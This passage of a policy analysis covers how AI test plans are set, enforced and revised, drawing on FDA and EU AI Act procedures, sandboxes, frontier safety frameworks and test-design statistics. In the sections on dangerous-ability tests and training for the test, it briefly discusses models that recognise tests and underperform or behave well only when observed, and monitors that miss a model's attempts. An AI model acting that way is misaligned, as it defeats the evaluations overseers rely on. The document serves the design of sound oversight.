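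Sequential designs correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each one keeps the overall risk at 5%, as James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts. The main designs differ in when they make stopping easy:

- **Pocock** uses the same threshold at every look, about 2.2% if there are three. It gives a good chance of stopping early if the effect is large.
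- **O'Brien-Fleming** requires overwhelming evidence at first (about 0.05% at the first of three looks) and close to the ordinary 5% at the last.
- **Alpha spending** sets in advance how the 5% risk accumulates as data arrive. The team can then change the number and timing of looks, provided the results so far don't influence when it looks.

A Pocock design with two analyses needs up to 10% more participants than a study with one. If the effect is as large as expected, the design needs 22% fewer on average, because the trial often stops at the first analysis. When a trial is monitored for harm, the greater chance of stopping early seems worth the extra participants. Teams can also stop for futility, when the final result is very unlikely to be significant, but they must not treat futility in an uplift study as evidence of safety. A death or a break-in should pause a trial the first time it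 happens, regardless of these thresholds.

At a gate between stages, repeating a test after a failure is riskier than checking the results repeatedly during a single test. Suppose a system fails on average once in 1,000 tasks, and each test uses 3,000 new tasks. If the developer retests after each failed test with a repair that doesn't work, the chance of at least one test with no failures in five attempts is 23%. A plan can limit the number of attempts or require more clean runs after each failure.

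*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a stopping rule based on the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. Testers continue until the upper bound on that chance falls below a limit set in advance, and the rule stays valid even if they check after every run. The method builds on a wartime idea also used to estimate how many animal species remain undiscovered: if many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably more to come.

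In a test on records of real coding agents, the rule gave tighter bounds than the standard estimate corrected for repeated checks. The rule counts kinds of failure without accounting for their severity, so a plan needs separate limits on known failures.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

The calculations so far concern how often a system fails in ordinary use. They don't apply to a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a network, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Once testers have reproduced a success and checked the scoring, the model has the ability, even if 99 other attempts failed.

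Failing to elicit an ability from a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it, since the testers may have used poor prompts or tools. Kaur argues that testers can't interpret a failure without a positive control, a model known to have the ability. If their methods also fail on that model, their failure with the new one means little.

Interpreting a failed testing campaign also requires knowing how often the same methods appear to succeed against acceptably safe models. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. Achieving the same effect with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them if the harm rate were 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would cut the odds only to two-thirds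 of what they were.

When an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each to the last answer, they count as one test campaign, not 100 independent tests. The evidence is weaker still if the model recognises the test and underperforms, because the positive control, a model known to have the ability, may not have done the same. At a gate for a dangerous ability, the plan should therefore set a pass mark, the effort testers must put in, and the success rate they must reach on the control.

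### Very rare catastrophes

For the worst harms, even one failure in a million uses may be too many, and no affordable test can rule that out. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. If users then had 100 million conversations, they would encounter it about ten times.

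A sample large enough to contain a rare failure can still be too small for auditors to notice it. OpenAI sampled roughly 700,000 conversations after releasing GPT-5.4. By the rule of three, finding no cases of a known, easily recognised failure in that sample would rule out a rate above about 0.0004%. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the team put the lowest rate it could detect at about 0.003%, nearly seven times higher, because it assumed that its auditors would reliably spot a new kind only after ten occurrences and allowed for up to ten new kinds.

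Developers of self-driving cars also depend on large-scale use for such evidence, and *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that the missing evidence is itself a reason not to allow that use. Bishop and colleagues cite an estimate that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as the average American driver. If assessors were already 90% confident that it was 100 times safer, 69 million miles would be enough. Evidence from before the trial can reduce the testing needed, but someone has to justify the assessors' confidence.

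Statistical methods can help estimate rare behaviour from a small sample. Angell and colleagues alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. If half the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. The team could estimate rates of that size from 500 samples. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to only one request. Even a harmless rewording of the request can change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

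*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a small test set to billions of uses. This works only if the test set captures the extreme cases and future requests resemble past ones. Both methods would fail if a new tool made a new kind of harm possible.

Other industries supplement testing with evidence about how engineers built the system. Aviation rules call for catastrophic failures to occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this through testing would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western regulators don't ask for that proof for design faults, and instead accept evidence that the manufacturer followed rigorous engineering practices. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks, including statistical tests. Frontier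 developers can't simply copy the aviation approach, because many established methods for verifying conventional software don't work on machine learning.

Developers can also add barriers, so that a catastrophe requires several failures at once. If a model attempts a dangerous action once in 1,000 tasks and a separate monitor misses one attempt in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million, and testers can check each part with about 3,000 suitable trials. This calculation holds only if the two fail independently. If the monitor misses one in ten of the kind of attempts this model makes, the combined rate is one in 10,000. Testers therefore have to measure the monitor on the model's own attempts, which are scarce when the model is fairly safe.

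## How a plan is agreed, changed and enforced

A pass mark has little force if either side can change it after seeing the results. A developer whose system narrowly failed will want an easier mark, and a regulator that has become nervous since signing may want 800 test runs instead of 400. The parties therefore need rules for when, if ever, they can reopen the plan.

In a typical procedure, the developer proposes a plan, and the authority reviews it and raises any objections within a set time. Both sides sign a version they can accept and can then amend it only on agreed grounds. After the tests, someone reports the results, and the consequence named in the plan follows. Existing laws contain parts of this procedure, but they bind the parties to different things.

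| Instrument | How the parties settle the plan | What the authority commits itself to | How the plan can change | What success brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US special protocol assessment (drugs) | The company proposes and the FDA agrees in writing | Accepting the trial's design | By written agreement, or by the FDA alone if a serious scientific issue emerges | Evidence the FDA will consider, but no guarantee of approval |
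| US change control plan (medical devices) | The manufacturer proposes and the FDA authorises | Allowing the listed changes without a new application | Usually through a new application | Permission to release the changed device |
| EU sandbox plan | The company and the authority agree | Guidance, and no AI Act fines if the company follows the plan and guidance | By agreement | Written proof and an exit report |
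| EU real-world testing plan (Article 60) | The company submits and the authority approves, sometimes by silence | Allowing the test | The authority can order changes | Data for a later check against the law |
| EU real-world testing plan (Article 60a) | The company and the authority agree, in countries that allow such tests | Allowing the test | Under the national framework | Data for a later check against the law |

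Lawmakers designed none of the five for frontier models.

### Agreeing on a drug trial in advance

A company about to start a decisive drug trial can ask the FDA for a special protocol assessment. It sends the agency the full protocol, with questions about the trial's design, size, main outcome and statistical analysis. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days, accepting the protocol or explaining its objections. If the two sides agree, the FDA puts the agreement in writing.

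Under US law, once the trial has started, the agreement can change only if the company and the FDA both consent in writing, or if the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug finds that a substantial scientific issue has emerged since testing began. The issue must be essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective, so a new reviewer can't reopen the plan just because they would have preferred a different design. If the company doesn't follow the protocol, the FDA need not honour the agreement.

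The FDA used this exception against the drug company Amarin. The two had agreed on a trial of Vascepa, a purified fish oil, in people who took statins but still had high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The drug lowered triglycerides, which was the agreed measure of success. But in October 2013 the FDA withdrew the agreement, because large trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevents heart attacks and strokes. Amarin's next large trial counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events among 8,179 people and found a 25% lower risk with Vascepa. The FDA approved the wider use in December 2019.

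The FDA had agreed to a proxy that later evidence undermined. AI test plans also rely heavily on proxies, so they should list the discoveries that would reopen them, starting with any that would undermine the plan's stated assumptions. If someone shows that Larch's activity log misses some actions, for example, the authority should be able to reopen the plan even though Larch has passed. This exception can cause delays, and patients waited six years for a use of the drug that the FDA eventually approved. Without the exception, the FDA would have had to keep accepting an outcome it no longer trusted.

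### Approving changes before they happen

Manufacturers of medical software may want to retrain their models often, and submitting a new application each time would be slow. A 2022 law allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe in the plan the changes they intend to make, set out how they will develop, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks.

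Suppose a manufacturer sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Under its plan, the manufacturer can retrain the software for new brands of scanner and release each new version to hospitals without a new application, provided that the version finds at least 90% of the strokes in a reserved set of scans. The plan doesn't cover looking for tumours as well, because that is a new use. If the manufacturer goes outside the plan, it may be selling the software illegally.

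Similar plans could cover many updates to frontier systems, such as a new filter or a revised instruction in the scaffold. They suit new weights less well, because a retrained model may have abilities that nobody listed. A plan can still set the tests for a new model in advance, but those tests can't cover everything that might have changed.

### The EU sandbox plan

In the EU, an AI regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time before putting it on the market. *Art. 57 AI Act* requires every member state to have at least one national sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, either its own or one it shares with other countries. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified parts of the Act, postponed the original deadline by a year.

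The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which must include the plan for any real-world testing. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) listed what a sandbox plan should contain:

- details of the company and the system
- a timeline with an end date
- the objectives and scope of the work
- the legal requirements under examination
- any use of personal data
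- safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents, where the risks call for them
- the real-world testing plan, if there is one.

The draft list has no acceptance criterion, so a company could agree to a complete plan without agreeing what result would count as a failure. The parties could still add a criterion, and a careful authority would insist on one.

The Commission adopted the final rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. They bind every authority that runs a sandbox under the Act. According to the recitals (the explanatory introduction to an EU law), reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), authorities should use common templates and depart from them only where strictly necessary. Small companies take part for free unless exceptional costs arise, and rejected applicants may have a right to appeal.

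Under the draft, the company and the authority could update the plan or extend the project only if both agreed. The authority could suspend a project if the company breached the plan, if testing revealed a significant risk that nobody could reduce, or if the company gave good reasons for stopping. The Greek business site newmoney reports in *ΕΕ* that the final rules oblige authorities to suspend a project that poses serious and irreparable risks. An authority that suspends a project must give the EU's AI Office its reasons without undue delay.

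The main legal benefit of following the plan is that authorities cannot fine a company for infringing the AI Act, provided it also meets the plan's conditions and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. A company that ignores the plan loses this protection. Either way, it remains liable for any damage its experiment causes to others.

A company leaving a sandbox receives an exit report describing the work and its results, and can ask for written proof of the activities it carried out. Leaving does not mean that the authority has approved the system, and it gives no presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a product meets the rules. Inspectors must still do their checks, but they must take both documents "positively into account" and use them to speed up the checks to a reasonable extent. A buyer who sees a system advertised as "tested in an EU sandbox" would learn almost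 nothing about how well it performed, and may not be able to look it up, because the full exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree.

### Real-world tests outside a sandbox

A company can also test a high-risk system, such as one for hiring or assessing creditworthiness, on real users without joining a sandbox. The 2026 amendments extended this route to AI in products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the new testing provisions from 2 August 2026.

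Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, the company first writes a real-world testing plan. The plan must describe the test's objectives, methods, location, duration and participants, and how the company will organise and monitor it. The Act leaves the detailed contents to further rules from the Commission, and its definition of the plan doesn't include a pass mark.

The company submits the plan to the national market surveillance authority, which checks products against the law. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved under the Act, except in countries whose law doesn't recognise approval by silence. This rule prevents a slow authority from blocking useful research, but it could also let an understaffed authority approve a dangerous test without reading the plan.

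The test may last no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand. The limit covers only time, so the plan has to limit how many users take part and what the system can do. The EU AI Act (2024) allows authorities to waive the time limit for tests inside a sandbox.

Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires the company to obtain participants' freely given, informed consent before the test begins, and participants can withdraw at any time. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible. In those cases, the test must not negatively affect participants, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards.

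If something goes wrong, the authority can suspend or end the test or order the company to change any part of it. Article 76 of the EU AI Act requires the authority to give its grounds and explain how the company can challenge the decision. The power to intervene gives the authority more freedom than the FDA has under a special protocol assessment, which seems right for a test that could harm people while it is running. An order to change the test's pass mark should require much stronger grounds than an order to stop a harmful test.

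Article 60a of the EU AI Act, which the 2026 regulation added, covers AI in another group of regulated products, including cars, aircraft and trains. Member states can choose whether to allow real-world tests of these systems. A country that allows them must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it, and require the company and the authority to agree on a testing plan. Article 60a keeps many of Article 60's conditions, including consent and the time limit, but not the rule that treats an authority's silence as approval, so a carmaker can't test under this article until the authority has agreed to a plan with it.

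### How far these rules reach frontier models

A frontier model is not a high-risk system in itself. If a company uses one to build a tool for screening job applicants, the rules for high-risk systems can apply to the tool, while the model's developer has separate duties under the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Sandboxes are open to any provider within the scope of the Act, but much of their practical value is in preparing high-risk systems for the checks they will face.

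The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may also set up a sandbox at EU level. The sandbox would cover systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot or an agent, and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and some that the police and financial institutions provide.

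In such a sandbox, a frontier developer and a public authority could agree on a plan for the developer's main product. But the AI Office doesn't have to create one, and small and medium-sized companies would have priority for places. Entry would also be voluntary, so any frontier developer could release its product without a sandbox plan.

Regulation 2026/1744 contains a binding requirement for testing before release, but it is much narrower. The AI Office is responsible for testing a system before it goes on the market if the Office supervises the system, the system is high-risk, and the law requires an outside assessment. The Commission must assign this work to approved assessment bodies. Most uses of a general chatbot would not meet these conditions.

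### Early experience with sandboxes

Spain began working with the Commission on a pilot in 2022, well before the Act became law. By summer 2025 it was still the only member state with a fully working AI sandbox, and 16 countries had not announced official plans, according to *Regulatory Sandbox*, an article in the German outlet Digital Magazin. Some countries may have progressed since, but the extra year shows that many needed more time.

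The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) finds that sandboxes can help regulators write better policies and companies comply with the law. It also cites a World Bank warning, based on financial technology, that paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh these benefits. Negotiating a serious test plan takes people who understand both the law and the technology, and an authority with two such people can't supervise 20 projects well.

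Even the purpose of a sandbox is unsettled. ZEVEDI (2026), a German research centre that reported on a pilot project, lists several possible functions, including legal learning, innovation support and testing, and leaves open which of them will define AI Act sandboxes. A company that joins for legal advice may come to understand its obligations better but still have little evidence that its product is safe.

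Companies may also choose the country whose authority scrutinizes them least. The common rules in Regulation 2026/2487 should reduce that risk, although national authorities will still negotiate the individual plans. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) wanted authorities to consider a project's objectives and scope when selecting participants, which would let them turn down a vague project before negotiating a plan.

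The timetable may make sandboxes less useful at first. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. That is four months after the deadline for opening national sandboxes. The Commission's draft gave authorities up to three months to decide on an application. If a sandbox opened on the deadline, a company that applied that day might have one month left for testing before the rules apply.

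On 4 December 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a recommendation about regulatory sandboxes for all kinds of products. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, the recommendation calls for procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm. Unlike the AI Act's rules, it is not binding.

### Training for the test

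A serious drawback of agreeing on a test in advance is that the developer then knows what the system must do to pass. In the best-known example, Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test.

The official US test was public and followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software used signals such as steering, speed, running time and air pressure to detect when a car was being tested. The car ran its full emissions controls during the test but reduced them on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the US limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

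Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. When regulators followed up, Volkswagen offered a recall that didn't solve the problem. In September 2015 it admitted what it had done, after US regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

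An AI system could end up doing something similar without anyone planning it. A developer might train a model on tasks much like those in the plan, or keep correcting failures on the known tasks while other failures remain. A model may also learn to behave well in situations that look like tests. Since recent models often identify a situation as a possible test, this is a practical concern even if the developer acts in good faith.

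### Tests the developer has not seen

One answer is a held-back test, in which the parties agree on the type of task but the developer doesn't see the specific tasks. In the specimen plan, the developer knows that Larch must repair code without leaving its folder, but the outside tester keeps 100 of the 400 tasks secret so that the developer can't train Larch on them.

The specimen plan should also set a separate limit for violations in the held-back tasks. Suppose Larch breaks the rule once in the 300 known tasks and five times in the 100 held-back ones. It could still pass, because the plan allows six violations in total, two in the shortcut tasks and four in the hidden-instruction tasks. But if the two sets were equally hard, there would be only about a 0.4% chance of at least five of the six violations falling among the held-back tasks. The plan should require an investigation if the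 two rates differ this much.

The outside tester may simply have written harder tasks. To check, the testers can run both sets on another company's model, which nobody has trained on the known tasks. If that model also does much worse on the held-back set, harder tasks probably explain the difference.

Dividing the tests into known and held-back tasks can also reduce the evidence the authority can rely on. If the authority suspects that the developer trained for the known tasks, it should count only the 100 held-back runs. Even if all 100 are clean, the upper bound on Larch's failure rate is about 3%, compared with 0.75% if all 400 runs are counted and clean. With a limit of five expected failures, the trial could then cover about 170 tasks, or four per programmer, instead of 670. A developer that wants a larger trial therefore has a reason to ask for more held-back tasks.

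Secret test items can lose their value after one use. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can record every task, so the tester has to replace the items before the next gate or run the model on separate equipment. Secret items also don't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests by recognising the procedure, without needing any secret information. A week after disclosing the case, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it might test cars in other driving conditions, without saying which. The EU began requiring emissions tests on public roads in 2017. Testers of AI systems can also vary the setting and compare the results with behaviour in real use.

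Developers can reasonably object that secret tests are unfair. A developer may fail because a tester wrote a faulty question or went beyond what the parties had agreed, and it can't contest a question it has never seen. A regulator could also use a secret test to raise the standard without admitting it.

One reasonable compromise is to run AI tests like driving tests, in which learners know the skills they must show and the faults that will fail them but don't choose the route. The published plan can include the type and difficulty of the tasks, the scoring rules, the pass mark and some examples. The tester can lodge a sealed copy of the items with a third party before the test, so that nobody can change them later. After a failure, the developer should see the items that the system failed and be able to appeal to someone who didn't write them. The tester then has to retire those items, but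 replacing ten tasks does less harm than delaying a product because one task was faulty.

Some test items are too dangerous to show the developer, and others may be classified. An independent reviewer with the right clearance can check whether these items fit the agreed type. The developer still has to accept a judgement it can't fully examine, so such tests should make up as little of the plan as possible.

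### After a failure, a breach or a new version

A system that misses its pass mark should stay at its current stage. The developer can repair it and try again with new held-back tasks, within the plan's limits on retesting. An honest failure shouldn't lead to a fine, because a developer that expects to be fined will negotiate for easier tests. If the failure reveals a danger that may also exist in versions already on sale, the developer should have to check those versions immediately.

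A breach is different, because it affects whether anyone can trust the result, including a good one. The response should depend on what happened:

- If the team repeats a crashed run twice instead of once and reports it, the authority can decide whether the result still stands.
- If someone changes the scaffold halfway through without telling anyone, the result should not count, and the team should repeat the stage.
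- If the developer deletes failed runs or trains on stolen test items, the authority should stop any trial in progress and re-examine the developer's earlier passes. Where the law allows fines, this is the case for them.

Treating all three alike would teach staff to hide small mistakes. The developer also needs protection if the authority breaks the agreement, for example by demanding extra tests without naming a ground for reopening the plan. A developer that cannot appeal has little reason to agree to a plan.

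A voluntary plan is harder to enforce, and most plans for frontier models are voluntary. An outside tester usually can't stop a release or impose a fine, but a contract can give the tester the right to announce, without the developer's permission, that the developer missed a pass mark or broke the plan. The tester would need to secure that right before testing starts, because a developer with a bad result is unlikely to grant it.

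The plan lists the tests to repeat when the model changes. Someone outside the product team should classify each change, since the team has an interest in calling it minor. During a trial, the developer should change the model only to make urgent safety repairs. It can make these repairs immediately, but should tell the authority the same day, run the relevant tests afterwards, and report the results from before and after the repair separately.

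A supplier may update its model without telling the companies that build products on it. Their contracts should require advance notice of updates and access to the old version until they have tested the new one.

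## When the developer writes the plan

Nearly every frontier developer writes the test plan for its own models, approves it, runs most of the tests and decides what to do about the results. The plan is usually a safety framework, a public policy in which the company names the dangers it will test for, the level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards, and its response if a model reaches that level. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

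All twelve companies explain how they may change their framework, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine say when they would halt a release, eight say when they would halt development, and seven commit to bringing out a model's full ability in tests.

### What the companies promise

The promises are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

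Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so two honest readers could disagree about whether a model had passed. Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

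These scores describe documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also depend on the judgement of SaferAI, the nonprofit that did the scoring, which based its criteria on an earlier proposal by some of its own staff. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and a demanding standard can't explain that gap.

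OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows that a company can set test scores in advance and still keep much of its discretion. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it against preset scores that may indicate a dangerous ability. It then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence about whether the model has actually reached the threshold, and "may" ask outside experts for their views. OpenAI can use this discretion to be more cautious, and it says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. But outsiders can't predict from the framework what OpenAI will do with a given set of results.

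### How Anthropic revised its thresholds

Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do the whole job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

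Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0, which dropped that threshold. The new threshold is reached when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had previously used this measure for the next threshold up. Anthropic also stopped committing to the affirmative case and now recommends a "strong argument" to the whole industry.

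The larger change in version 3.0 concerned pausing. It dropped Anthropic's earlier description of the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have believed Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A footnote had always allowed exceptions, and the second version widened it to cover cases where competitors passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

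Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, if it stopped while less careful companies continued, it would lose influence without making the world safer. Second, crossing a threshold triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. The second is a frank description of what can go wrong when one organisation sets a threshold, tests against it and bears the consequences.

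Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it now publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers some internal models and explains the company's decisions to proceed. Williams and Freund prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. They still object to Anthropic setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact.

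Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. In April, Anthropic allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. In May, it changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic logs the changes publicly, and some of them made the framework stricter.

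The revisions may all have been sensible, but no outsider had to agree to them. Under a special protocol assessment, by contrast, a drug company cannot change the agreed measure of success during a trial without the FDA's written consent. Anthropic could remove a threshold two weeks after saying it was hard to tell whether its model was still below it. Given that timing, readers have no way to know whether Anthropic made the change for scientific reasons or because it was convenient.

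OpenAI has the same freedom. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it moved AI persuasion risk out of the framework and into other policies. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

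### What EU and California law adds

The EU AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses such a risk. The developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

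A developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model. A passage of the Code that METR quotes requires them to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer chooses where each tier begins. The Code also calls for independent evaluators in many cases, but a developer can go without them if, for example, it has searched and found nobody qualified.

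The AI Office doesn't have to approve the framework or the model before release, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself, demand changes, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The developer has a reason to write a plan it can defend, because the Commission may read it later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. They must publish any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law requires them to describe their thresholds but doesn't prescribe any.

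Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a score of 95. The law therefore discourages companies from ignoring their plans but also gives them a reason to promise less.

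Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet their legal duties. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework covers cases where its own practices go beyond the law. Having two documents lets a company experiment with stricter rules, but readers have to check which one contains a promise before assuming that a regulator could enforce it.

### The White House Accord

The newest federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The one-page document has four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, assigns an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee receive the reports.

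Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It is not legally binding, contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies, according to the National Law Review. The signatories acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law, according to the text in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after meeting the companies. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. By that date, the companies also "will aim" for their board committees to meet and review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor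 model safety'* that no date applies to the auditors' work.

The deadlines therefore allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't specify a single testing method or a government-appointed auditor. It also sets no qualifications for auditors and doesn't require anyone to publish their reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI presents its agreements with four embedded evaluators as fulfilling the Accord.

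Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer's plan requires 50 easy tests, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the developer ran all 50. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the related problem that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow set of controls for an endorsement of the whole system. The objection is valid even though Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules for auditors.

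The administration may go further. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, said in October that the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance.

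### How a truthful test can mislead

True results from a test designed to suit the developer are harder to deal with than false results, which an auditor can detect. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, analyses this problem through the example of a prosecutor who chooses an investigation to win as many convictions as possible. The same numbers apply to a developer seeking approval.

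Suppose 30 of every 100 AI systems are safe, and nobody can tell which without a test. A regulator approves a system if, given the evidence, it is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no test, each system is only 30% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves none.

The developer now designs a test that every safe system passes, along with a share q of the unsafe ones. A system that passes is safe with probability:

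P = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × q)

The developer wants as many passes as possible, so it raises q until P falls to 0.5, which happens at q = 3/7. All 30 safe systems then pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, and the regulator approves all 60.

| Test | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's best test if the regulator requires 50% | 30 | 30 | 60 |
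| Developer's best test if the regulator requires 90% | 30 | 3.3 | 33.3 |
| Fully revealing test | 30 | 0 | 30 |

In this model, the regulator gets no benefit from the test, even though the developer reports every result truthfully and the regulator knows how the test works and calculates the probability correctly. The regulator's 50% bar means that it considers a wrong approval exactly as bad as a wrong refusal. Without a test it would wrongly refuse 30 safe systems, and with the developer's test it wrongly approves 30 unsafe ones.

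Raising the bar to 90% forces the developer to design a better test that only 1 in 21 unsafe systems passes. The regulator then approves about 33 systems, a tenth of them unsafe. But the regulator has to commit to the higher bar beforehand. If it privately considers 50% good enough, it will be tempted to approve a system that is only 60% likely to be safe given its test result, and a developer who expects this will design a less strict test.

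The result depends on several assumptions:

- Both sides begin with the same estimate, 30%.
- The developer can design a test with any pass rates it likes, and has no private knowledge of whether its system is safe.
- The regulator knows the test's design and has no other evidence.
- The developer wants approval whether or not the system is safe.
- The regulator approves a system that only just reaches the bar.

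The last assumption hardly matters, since the developer could make the test slightly stricter. The fourth is too pessimistic, because real developers don't want to cause a disaster and face lawsuits and lost customers if they do. The third is probably too optimistic. If the regulator doesn't know how many unsafe systems would pass, the developer can make the test even easier. A second test by someone else would also change the result.

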